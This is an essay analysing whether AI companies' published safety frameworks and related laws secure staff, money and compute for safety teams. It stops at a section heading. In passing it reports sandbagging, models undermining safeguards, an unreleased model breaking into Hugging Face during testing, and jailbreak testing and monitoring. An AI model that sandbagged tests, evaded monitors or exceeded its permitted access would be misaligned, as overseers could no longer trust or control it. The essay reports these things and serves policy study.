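# Do Published AI Safety Frameworks Protect the Budgets of Safety Teams?

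## What do safety frameworks require AI companies to produce?

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. This takes huge numbers of specialised chips, so only a few firms do it, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three employ people to keep their models from causing serious harm. Some build filters that stop users from getting help with a biological weapon. Others protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft. Alignment researchers study how to make an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, and how to tell whether it does. For example, they might train a model to hide a goal and then see whether colleagues can find it.

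A safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The idea took hold in 2023, when models were improving quickly and no law dealt specifically with models that testing showed to be dangerous. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits the proposal to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that September, OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The British government added pressure by asking leading companies to publish safety policies before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Anthropic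 (2026) says on its policy page that it also wanted to offer an example that other companies could draw on.

### The if-then promise

The early frameworks were conditional promises. A company named a dangerous capability in advance and tested its models for it. If a model reached a set level of that capability, called a capability threshold, the company had to have a specified stronger safeguard in place before going further. These promises created work for the people who designed and ran the tests and for those who built the safeguards, who had to finish by the time a model reached the threshold.

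OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still has this form. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. In the cyber category, a model reaches High if, for example, it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have security controls, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI has promised to halt further development if a model reaches that threshold, until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

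That clause became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI suspected that Astra, a model in development, had reached Critical. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for about two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached Critical and needed stronger safeguards. The pause cannot be attributed to the clause alone. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had also broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and that breach might have been enough to stop the work.

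OpenAI announced at the same time that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023. By late September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It was still working on a framework to codify this practice. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for the 2025 text by early December.

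In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. It dropped that as a general rule in version 3, released in February 2026. In the current version, 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), Anthropic reasons that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. It therefore separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide list unilaterally. People still dispute whether this was a retreat.

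Version 3 of Anthropic's framework keeps some if-then promises. Once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic must maintain protections at least as strong as "ASL-3", its name for a package of filters, access rules and security controls. It also promises to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all its relevant competitors can show strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Much of the rest of version 3 requires Anthropic to write and publish documents. It must issue a Risk Report, an assessment of the risks from its models, every three to six months, so the people who write these reports have a deadline whether or not any model crosses a threshold. It must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it grades itself on but does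 not treat as hard commitments.

The threshold for automated research shows how the new arrangement works. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI capabilities are improving, or look set to improve, at twice the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic says it has met this threshold, judging by the models it expects to build. Under the 2025 pledge, the next question would have been whether adequate safeguards were in place. Under version 3, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic commits at this threshold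 to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap.

### What the companies now owe

The table lists the main outputs and what triggers each. The Google DeepMind column follows the September 2025 version of the company's framework, which calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Besides its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has to satisfy the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) describes the older framework as still the foundation. *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, on the trade site Blockport, reports the six-month rule for model reports.

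| Output | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Staff it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Each Risk Report; also the release of a significantly more capable model, or a finding that an internal model is significantly riskier | Each covered release, with further tests during development | Regular tests for early signs that a model is nearing a critical level | Test engineers; specialists in biology, chemistry and hacking |
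| Safeguards | A model reaches a chemical or biological threshold | High: before release. Critical: during development as well | A model reaches a critical level | Engineers who train filters; people who attack them to find gaps; misuse investigators |
| Security measures | The same thresholds; more at the automated research threshold | High, in any tracked category | A recommended security level for each critical level | Security engineers; insider-threat and physical security staff |
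| Risk or model reports | The calendar: every three to six months | A model report for covered models, with a check at least every six months on whether the most capable ones need updating | A safety case (a written argument that risk is manageable) at a critical level | Researchers who can defend the argument; policy and legal staff |
| Reviews | Outside review if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits important material; a procedural audit about once a year | Internal Safety Advisory Group advises on safeguards; yearly assessment of the governance framework | Review of the safety case before an outside launch | Senior managers; researchers who brief the reviewers |

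The staff column is inferred from the tasks, because the companies rarely publish who does what. Anthropic's October 2024 account of its ASL-3 plans gives some idea of the range of tasks. It planned access controls, real-time filters on prompts and answers, slower monitoring of completed exchanges, and rapid response to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). Staff have to vet trusted partners, retrain the filters when new attacks appear, and judge unclear cases. The planned security measures ranged from software inventories to fake model weights that would expose an intruder. Most of this work is upkeep that continues for as long as the company offers the model.

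The reports also take a lot of work to produce. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, devotes more than 60 pages to misalignment alone and makes its case in eight numbered claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Under the policy, in-house experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report, which goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

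Outside reviews vary in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but asked for no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used extensive additional non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A review of that depth also takes company staff time, since someone must gather the private material and answer questions about it.

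It is unclear whether the policy now requires such reviews. The requirement applies to models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the automated research threshold, but the November filing was based on expected models. The day before the filing, in the documentation for its newest released model, Anthropic had concluded that the model fell short of the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Some of Anthropic's practices go further than the policy. Amodei (2026), who runs the company, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's.

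### Required work and exploratory research

Required work is safety work whose output a framework or law requires the company to produce, such as testing a new model for its ability to help with biological weapons or drafting a Risk Report. Exploratory research is alignment research with no required output, whose results and direction nobody can fix in advance. Examples include trying to work out how people could supervise a model that understands a subject far better than they do, and studying some odd behaviour in a small model on a hunch that it might explain how larger ones learn to deceive. A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether an outsider could notice that the output was missing. Outsiders can notice that a Risk Report is months late, but only the researcher knows about a hunch that nobody followed up.

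Much safety work falls between required and exploratory research. Interpretability research, for example, tries to explain what a neural network is computing by examining its internal workings, and much of it began with no product in view. Anthropic's plan for the automated research threshold now includes systematic alignment assessments of its Claude models, "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability", with noteworthy findings to go into Risk Reports. Applying interpretability tools to new models is therefore required work. But a researcher might suspect that the tools rest on a wrong picture of how networks store concepts, and want a year to look for a better one. That would be exploratory research, which the plan supports indirectly at best. The word "meaningfully" also lets Anthropic decide how much interpretability to include.

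OpenAI's framework has a similar grey area because it tracks a risk only if it is measurable, among other criteria. OpenAI puts several risks that are hard to measure on a separate list of "Research Categories". These include sandbagging, where a model performs differently on a safety test than it would in real use, and models undermining safeguards. OpenAI promises to develop its understanding of these threats, improve the science of measuring them, and share summaries where feasible. It does attach some firm duties to the list, such as requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that reaches High in a tracked category. But the research itself has no deadline, and it would be hard to tell when OpenAI had broken its promise to do it.

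To do either sort of work, a team needs a budget, meaning the staff, money, computing power and calendar time it can use. These are poor substitutes for one another. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. The monitoring checks every token (the small units of text a model handles) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The Next Web reports that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power a run uses. A monitoring team with all the engineers it wanted would still fail if the company refused it the chips or scheduled the run before the monitor was ready.

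That leaves two claims to test. The first is that requirements protect the teams that meet them, because a company that has promised a report by a certain month cannot easily do without the people who write it. The second is that the same requirements leave exploratory research exposed, because no published promise prevents a company from cutting its funding when money is short or moving its staff to other work when a deadline requires more people.

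## Do frameworks or laws promise staff, money or compute?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's current frameworks do not promise safety teams a fixed number of staff, a sum of money or a share of the company's computing power. Nor do the European and Californian rules that apply to both companies. At most, these texts call for someone inside the company to ensure that resources are adequate.

A clause about resources can name a team, name an officer or committee, require the company to provide adequate resources, or fix an amount. An outsider could fairly easily discover that a named team no longer exists or, with access to the accounts, that the company didn't spend a fixed amount. It is much harder to show that a company failed to provide adequate resources.

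| Kind of clause | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Anthropic's RSP 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named team | None | None | None |
| Named officer or committee | Safety Advisory Group; OpenAI Leadership; the board's Safety and Security Committee | The same advisory group and board committee; several executives; the board of OpenAI Ireland | Responsible Scaling Officer; board; Long-Term Benefit Trust |
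| Duty to provide resources | Leadership is responsible for "resourcing the implementation" of the framework | None for safety work in general; the security programme is to "allocate resources effectively" | The officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources"; a plan to "resource and complete" ambitious security projects |
| Fixed amount | None | None | None |

### OpenAI

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, set up a dedicated Preparedness team to do the technical work and a Safety Advisory Group to review it (OpenAI, 2023). The 2025 version keeps the advisory group but refers only to "our team" when it describes who develops the tests, so OpenAI can merge, split or rename the testing team without amending the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this, according to Constantin's *OpenAI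 preparedness team* (2026). Either way, the 2025 framework does not promise to keep the team.

In place of the team, OpenAI now makes its "Leadership" responsible for providing resources. Leadership means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The clause is one line in an appendix, and its only example is "additional work on safeguards where necessary". The same person makes the final decision on whether to release a model and appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, who serve one-year terms. The group can recommend investments that it expects future models to need, but Leadership can reject its advice or act without it, so the people best placed to notice a shortage cannot fix it themselves. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review Leadership's decisions and ask for reports, and the board can reverse those decisions, presumably including a refusal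 to fund something.

OpenAI's framework comes closest to setting a headcount in its security rules. For any model that reaches a High threshold, it requires on-call staff around the clock to respond to security incidents. If someone must be at a desk at all hours, this takes at least five full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours and each employee works about 40. If staff can be on call from home, it takes fewer. The rule covers security staff, not the people who study or test models.

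Another passage in OpenAI's framework ties spending on safety research to a threshold. It says that large investments in safety research, operations and security need to be in place by the time a model reaches Critical in AI self-improvement, and that OpenAI must already have made significant progress on them at High. This would be a valuable promise if it were binding, but it appears in the column that explains the risk. The column that lists what OpenAI must do at High includes only security controls.

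The Frontier Governance Framework adds very little. It makes one legal entity, OpenAI OpCo LLC, answerable for compliance in California and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, answerable in the European Union, where the Irish company's board oversees the risks. A regulator can tell from this which entity to contact, but not how many people will do the work. OpenAI describes the document as the public summary of a fuller framework that it maintains under the European rules, so there may be more detail that is not public.

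OpenAI has been more specific about resources in its announcements. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company said it was increasing the computing power devoted to understanding how its systems reason and act, but the article gave no figure. The 20% OpenAI gave for monitoring is only an estimate of what monitoring currently requires, and the company could devote less to it if it found a more efficient method or lowered its standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also said that safety and alignment work would move first into the company's new secure computing environments, while a significant number of other jobs stayed paused. This helps the safety and alignment researchers, but only while other work is waiting to move.

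### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic lists "overseeing the implementation of this policy, including the allocation of sufficient resources" among the duties of its Responsible Scaling Officer. The first version of the policy committed Anthropic to appointing this officer, as GovAI notes. The 2026 rewrite kept the post but removed the general promise not to proceed without adequate safeguards. The resource clause is a little stronger than OpenAI's wording, since it sets a standard and gives the job to someone whose role is to carry out the policy. But Anthropic does not say how the officer should decide what is sufficient, or what happens if the chief executive refuses the officer's request for more people.

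The clause also covers only work under the policy. That clearly includes the staff who write Risk Reports and maintain the required safeguards, but it is less clear whether it includes alignment research. Maintaining the Frontier Safety Roadmap counts as work under the policy, and the Roadmap includes alignment goals, so the officer could reasonably argue that those goals need funding. A researcher whose project appears in neither document could not make that argument. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the reviewers examine procedure, not outcomes. They could confirm that the officer oversees resources, but they probably would not judge whether those resources were sufficient.

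Anthropic's firmest language is about security. The company says that once its models cross the automated research threshold, it will "resource and complete" significant "moonshot" projects, which are ambitious and possibly unconventional attempts to protect its systems from the world's best-equipped attackers. This goes further than a promise to do research, because a company cannot complete a project without paying for it. But Anthropic weakens the promise in a footnote, explaining that the list containing it only summarises commitments made elsewhere, including in the Roadmap, whose goals are not hard commitments. The list has no equivalent promise to resource a moonshot in alignment.

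Anthropic's RSP once included a figure for compute. Its early testing method used 1% of compute for elicitation, which means drawing out the most that a model can do, for example through extra training or better tools. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a requirement to match the effort it would expect from potential attackers, on the grounds that specific methods can become outdated. The 1% described how hard to push a model in a test and did not grant compute to a team, but a tester who could not get enough chips could have cited it. The new standard might justify more than 1% if attackers were likely to try harder, but the tester would first have to persuade others that they would.

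Google DeepMind's framework has long been vague about who does the work. The February 2025 version named internal councils that might review the company's plans for a risky model, but set no budget for the councils or for the staff who would carry out the plans. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a section on governance. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a Substack commentary, calls that section thin and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

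### The European code

The clearest resource clause is in the European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025 and signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The code sets out one way for companies to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act if their general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Under Measure 8.2, a signatory's management body must oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for managing that risk. These resources include staff, money, computing power and access to information, and should be appropriate to the risks from the company's models. An appendix contains a similar requirement for the teams that test the models.

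The company first decides what is appropriate. In the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often mean adopting at least the state of the art. An inspector can find out what the best current filter or test looks like, but the state of the art for a budget might mean whatever the most careful competitor spends, and companies do not publish that.

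The European Commission's AI Office could find out, however, because it can ask companies for information. People who drafted the chapter said in a statement on the *AI Act Documents* page that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it. With so few companies, the office could compare the size of their testing teams and ask the company with the smallest team why it is so small. It would have to adjust for differences between the companies, since a firm that releases three models a year needs fewer testers than one that releases ten.

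The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Code is voluntary, and a company may show in other ways that it complies with the Act. A small safety budget would therefore probably not be an offence in itself. The Commission would have to show that the company had failed to assess or reduce its risks, and could use the budget as evidence of why.

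### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company assesses dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects model weights and responds to serious incidents. The company must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. The law does not require companies to disclose how many people do this work or what it costs. The closest requirement is to describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out its framework, which a company can do without mentioning a budget.

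SB 53 adds a duty for large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and it prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they do. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the revenue test covers. The penalty alone would therefore rarely make hiring a testing team cheaper than going without one, though the embarrassment of a public case might matter more.

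If a company wrote into its Californian framework that it would keep 50 people on model testing, the attorney general could hold it to that number for as long as the text stood. This gives companies a reason to leave such numbers out. Enforceability also depends on which document contains the promise. Anthropic states in the RSP that it handles legal requirements such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, so the officer's duty to oversee "sufficient resources" is in the voluntary document. OpenAI's framework for California, the Frontier Governance Framework, has no general resource clause but refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on governance. In Appendix B, OpenAI makes its Leadership responsible for resourcing. A court would have to decide whether that cross-reference makes the duty enforceable in California, and "resourcing" is so vague that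 enforcing it might not achieve much.

In August 2026, OpenAI called for changes to SB 53, including a requirement to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. This requirement would make every covered company use computing power for monitoring, but it would not specify how much.

New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025 and is due to take effect in January 2027. After amendments agreed with the governor, it closely follows California's approach, regulating what companies publish and report but setting no minimum for safety staff or spending. The version the legislature first passed would have required companies to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, but not to give them a budget. Bills on frontier AI are also pending in Congress.

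### Who can change the promises

A safety framework, unlike a contract, has no second party who must agree before the terms change. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation. Leadership then decides, though the board can reverse the decision. The person with the duty to provide resources can therefore also approve a new version that removes that duty. OpenAI has promised to review the framework at least once a year, but sets no notice period for changes.

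The Frontier Governance Framework has a more detailed procedure for updates. Several executives, including the Head of Preparedness, may propose them, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the board committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland. OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of making them. SB 53 sets the same 30-day limit for material changes to a company's framework, so a company can drop a commitment and tell the public almost a month later.

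Anthropic must publish a new version of the RSP on or before the day it takes effect. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto under the policy. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes tightened the policy, such as the April update, which let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report. Google DeepMind has issued four versions of its framework in just under two years and published the latest without a press release.

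A company's ability to change its framework quickly is most worrying when a requirement is about to become expensive. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill and access to steal a model's weights. Eight days later, it activated the ASL-3 protections for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the dangers behind the standard did not depend much on the few employees who could steal a model. That may well be right, but the change also meant its security team had less to build before the release.

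Frameworks can also change too slowly. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 Preparedness Framework that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical threshold. But the update was still unfinished in August 2026, when OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached one. Staff therefore had to decide which jobs to pause and which safeguards to build without a finished standard for a Critical model.

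A company could often cut its safety budget without amending its framework. Anthropic, for example, would have to change its policy before it could stop publishing Risk Reports, but it could halve the number of people who write them without changing the policy.

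## How can a requirement protect a budget it never mentions?

Suppose a company has said it will not release a model without a written assessment of its risks. If the assessment takes longer than everything else left to do, each extra week spent on it delays the release by a week. Delay costs money, which matters to many people outside the safety team, such as product managers who have promised customers a launch date. These people therefore have a reason to want the assessment team well staffed, even if they think the risks are imaginary.

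Project managers call the chain of tasks that sets the earliest possible finishing date the critical path. A framework that puts safety work on this path acts as a forcing function, a public commitment meant to make a company finish work it would otherwise postpone. The argument has five steps:

1. The company says it will not release a model until it has a particular output, such as a test result or a working safeguard.
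2. Its leaders really would hold the release for that output.
3. The output takes longer than the rest of the work on the release.
4. More staff or computing power would finish it sooner.
5. The delay would cost more than the extra resources.

If all five hold, the safety team can get a bigger budget without persuading anyone about risk, because it only has to show that everyone else is waiting for it.

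### Who has made the argument

A version of this argument appeared in the first proposals for frameworks. In September 2023, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* described an RSP as committing a developer to succeed at its protective measures if it wants to keep scaling up its models. Two months later, *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) advised companies to turn their frameworks into product and research requirements that drive each team's plans, including for expansion. Amodei said staff should expect a missed deadline to affect the company's ability to train models and ship products on time. He added that several Anthropic teams, including security and interpretability, had already needed to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for the first ASL-3 models.

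The clearest version comes from Nick Joseph, who ran the stage of training that used most of Anthropic's computing power. In an interview recorded in May 2024, he told 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit with a podcast, that the policy put safety teams "under the same pressure as our product teams", because unfinished safeguards could stop a model from earning revenue. About once a week, someone from a safety team asked him when a model would reach ASL-3, because their deadline was the arrival of a capability and nobody could predict the date. His own team also had to plan around the policy. While it trained Claude 3, its plans depended on the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and staff had to prepare those tests early so that training would not stop to wait for them.

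Joseph's account is useful because the policy could have stopped his own work. But he says that people paid close attention to the safety teams' schedule, not that those teams got what they asked for. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) comes a little closer to budgets. It reports that the policy helped to frame discussions of project timelines and headcount, but it also calls strong executive backing "essential", so the policy may not have been enough by itself. All these accounts come from an organisation that promoted the idea or a company that had adopted it.

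Joseph also liked that the policy measures whether the company succeeded rather than whether it invested a certain amount. That is a sensible way to judge safeguards, but it doesn't help a team that manages to deliver on far too small a budget.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A company expects a new model to earn $40 million a week. It will not release the model without a risk report, which takes 10 staff 10 weeks or 14 staff 8 weeks. The engineering takes 8 weeks, and both jobs start on the same day.

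With 10 people on the report, the company can release the model after ten weeks. With 14, it can release after eight and gain two weeks of revenue, or $80 million. If each person costs $1 million a year, the four extra staff cost $4 million a year. The model earns more than that in a day, so the product manager should support hiring them.

A fifteenth person would save nothing, because even if the report then took seven weeks, the engineering would still take eight. Four more exploratory researchers would also save nothing on this release. They might discover that the report's main test is misleading, which could matter more than anything else the company did that year, but the product manager would see $4 million in costs and the same launch date.

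The team's case for more staff also depends on how quickly the engineers work. If the engineers finished in six weeks, the 14-person report team would be holding up the release again and could ask for more staff, but if they took ten, the original 10 people would be enough.

A company often doesn't know whether a model will need the required output, because it hasn't yet found out whether the model crosses a threshold. The team may still be worth hiring in advance. With a 10% chance of needing the report, the four extra staff would save $8 million on average, twice their cost. They would break even at a 5% chance. Joseph said more generally in 2024 that once safety goals line up with commercial ones, companies will plan ahead for them as they do for anything commercial.

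The $80 million estimate is probably too high for some releases. It counts two weeks of revenue as lost, but if customers bought the model two weeks later and its successor was also delayed by two weeks, the company would mostly be postponing its income. The cost could be higher than $80 million if a rival used the delay to win customers permanently.

Anthropic's actual rule is also looser than the one in the example. Its full Risk Reports are due on a regular schedule, so releases don't normally wait for them. Anthropic must produce a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and that analysis is more likely to delay the release.

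### Pressure without a blocked release

Anthropic can release a model even if it misses a goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. But it hopes the Roadmap will push it to do work that is hard to "prioritize and resource", partly because such work needs several parts of the company to cooperate and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of RSP version 3, thinks the older versions got most of their force from everyone at Anthropic knowing that a goal was public and had the leadership's support. Anyone who put the goal at risk, even by doing nothing, would meet resistance and might have to answer to someone more senior. Missing the goal would lead to public embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews. Karnofsky considers this a strong incentive, though weaker than the possibility of having to stop training new models.

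A requirement may be most useful for getting time from people in other teams. A filter against jailbreaks, for instance, needs help from the engineers who run production systems and from the staff who handle complaints when the filter blocks harmless requests. These people have other priorities and don't report to the filter team. If the team wants a week of an engineer's time, it can point to a goal that the chief executive has publicly endorsed.

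But nobody can put a dollar figure on the embarrassment of missing a goal. The product manager in the example can compare $4 million with $80 million, whereas an executive choosing between a Roadmap goal and a product launch knows only what the launch is worth. The choice then depends on how much the leaders care about the goal, and they may care less in a bad quarter. GovAI notes that the Roadmap and Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting, so Anthropic also has some control over how embarrassing a missed goal looks.

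Although this pressure is weaker, it can apply to work that no release depends on, such as the alignment goals in the Roadmap.

### Where the protection stops

The product manager wants a report good enough for the release and has no reason to pay for a better one. Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case that its models are risky, but Karnofsky accepts that nothing in the policy forces the reports to be good. He relies on committed staff and on outsiders who can compare different companies' reports. Version 2 of the policy also let Anthropic use interim measures to bring the risk down to an acceptable level if it could not implement the ASL-3 safeguards immediately. A company with that option has less reason to pay for the full safeguards early.

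The requirement also protects the output rather than the team, so a company can meet it by borrowing people. When Anthropic first ran its tests on Claude 3, its capabilities teams, whose usual job was to improve the models, did much of the work. Joseph's explanation was sound. A weak attempt to draw out a dangerous ability might miss it, so the company wanted its best researchers to try. But borrowed staff return to their old jobs afterwards, and the safety team is no larger. A company can also pay outsiders. By May 2024, Anthropic was testing partnerships with external organisations for some of its evaluations.

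Automation could have a larger effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal to build an in-house method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic tested its automated system on eight questions from the bounty, against three generations of the filters that guard against biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. Anthropic met the goal almost three months early. It hasn't said that it will employ fewer people as a result, but a team that had justified its headcount by the number of jailbreaks it could find would now need another argument. Writing and checking risk reports may be automated too, since the August 2026 Risk Report already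 includes Claude's review of the report's misalignment assessment.

A company can also change its own requirements. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. It said that the extra days had improved the tests and that a longer interval would prevent rushed work. The change gave the testers more time for each round, and time is part of a budget. But it also halved the number of rounds required each year, which weakens the case for a large permanent team. In the example, a company could get the same $80 million by shortening the report until 10 people could write it in eight weeks, and it would be more tempted to do so if a delay cost more.

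All of this assumes that leaders would hold the release. In the example, if the company was certain to need the report but its leaders saw less than a 5% chance that they would wait for it, the four extra staff would not be worth their cost. Deadlines that do not block a release are easier to move. In April 2026, Anthropic set a target of 15 May for the first phase of a project on working under extreme security. Ten days before the deadline, it moved the target to 30 September because it wanted the resources for a broader security goal, which it thought would do more for safety. The published goal did not keep resources on the project during those months, though moving them may have been the right decision, and Anthropic did finish the phase by the new date.

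There is also evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept costly delays. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 he announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This makes it easier to believe that the company would wait for a required safeguard. How much the pause helps any particular team depends on what will end it. The people building a safeguard can work out what each extra engineer would save if the pause ends when that safeguard is ready, but not if it ends when executives feel comfortable.

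A requirement can also fail by being too hard. If no team the company could afford would meet it in time, one more hire doesn't help, and leaders will start looking for a way around it. Anthropic faced this problem with the security it expected to need for later models. According to a RAND report it cited, the strictest standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible". Karnofsky concluded that a forcing function works best when the goal is ambitious but achievable. He also felt enormous pressure to say that models had not reached the thresholds that would trigger such requirements, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

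Difficult requirements can still help exploratory research if leaders take them seriously early enough. In 2023, Amodei expected the safeguards for ASL-3 models to need research breakthroughs, and thought the next level would probably require a detailed understanding of what happens inside a model. A company that believed this would have a reason to fund interpretability research years before it had to produce results. Joseph said Anthropic did a lot of safety research beyond the next level for roughly this reason. But a product manager with a launch in eight weeks gains nothing from this research, so the funding has to come from someone who plans further ahead.

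### What the evidence should show

The table lists what should happen if the argument and its limits are right. Growth in a safety team is weak evidence by itself, because a company that doubles in size will probably add people almost everywhere. The evidence is stronger if the team grows faster than the company, or keeps its staff while other teams lose theirs. Even then, something other than the framework may be the reason. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic decided not to set a new Roadmap goal for its data retention work, saying that other internal processes would create enough pressure to get it done.

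| Claim | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Required work gets resources when a release depends on it | Teams get more people and chips as a threshold or launch approaches, especially if their work is the slowest part | Leaders leave a required team short-staffed while a finished product waits for it |
| Protection stops at the minimum | Funding levels off once the output is good enough to allow release, even if staff think the work is thin | Companies keep paying for better tests and reports than their rules demand |
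| Protection follows the output | Reports and tests continue after companies break up, replace or automate the teams that produced them | The same teams keep their staff even when the company has a cheaper way to get the work done |
| Protection needs a real cost for failure | Companies postpone goals that do not block a release more often than those that do | Voluntary goals get resources just as reliably as conditions for release |
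| Near-term requirements do not protect exploratory research | Exploratory teams lose more people in cuts and reorganisations, or lend them to required work before launches | Exploratory teams keep their people and computing power as reliably as required teams do |

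## Where did Anthropic's policy direct effort?

The most detailed insider account of how a safety framework changed a company's work is Karnofsky's, published in February 2026 on the day Anthropic released version 3 of the RSP. He thinks the policy was a partial success on defences against people who want help with chemical and biological weapons, had mixed results on the protection of model weights, and did harm on preparation for ASL-4, the safety level above ASL-3.

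Karnofsky has a stake in this account. He worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the RSP, and spent about a year pushing for the rewrite that he led. He is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He therefore has reason to say that the original idea worked but the details needed replacing. But he saw the work first-hand, and parts of his account are awkward for him. For example, he accepts some of the blame for an emphasis on model weights that he now questions. He gives no budget figures, and the few staffing and computing numbers available come from Anthropic's own reports and papers.

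### Defences against biological and chemical weapons

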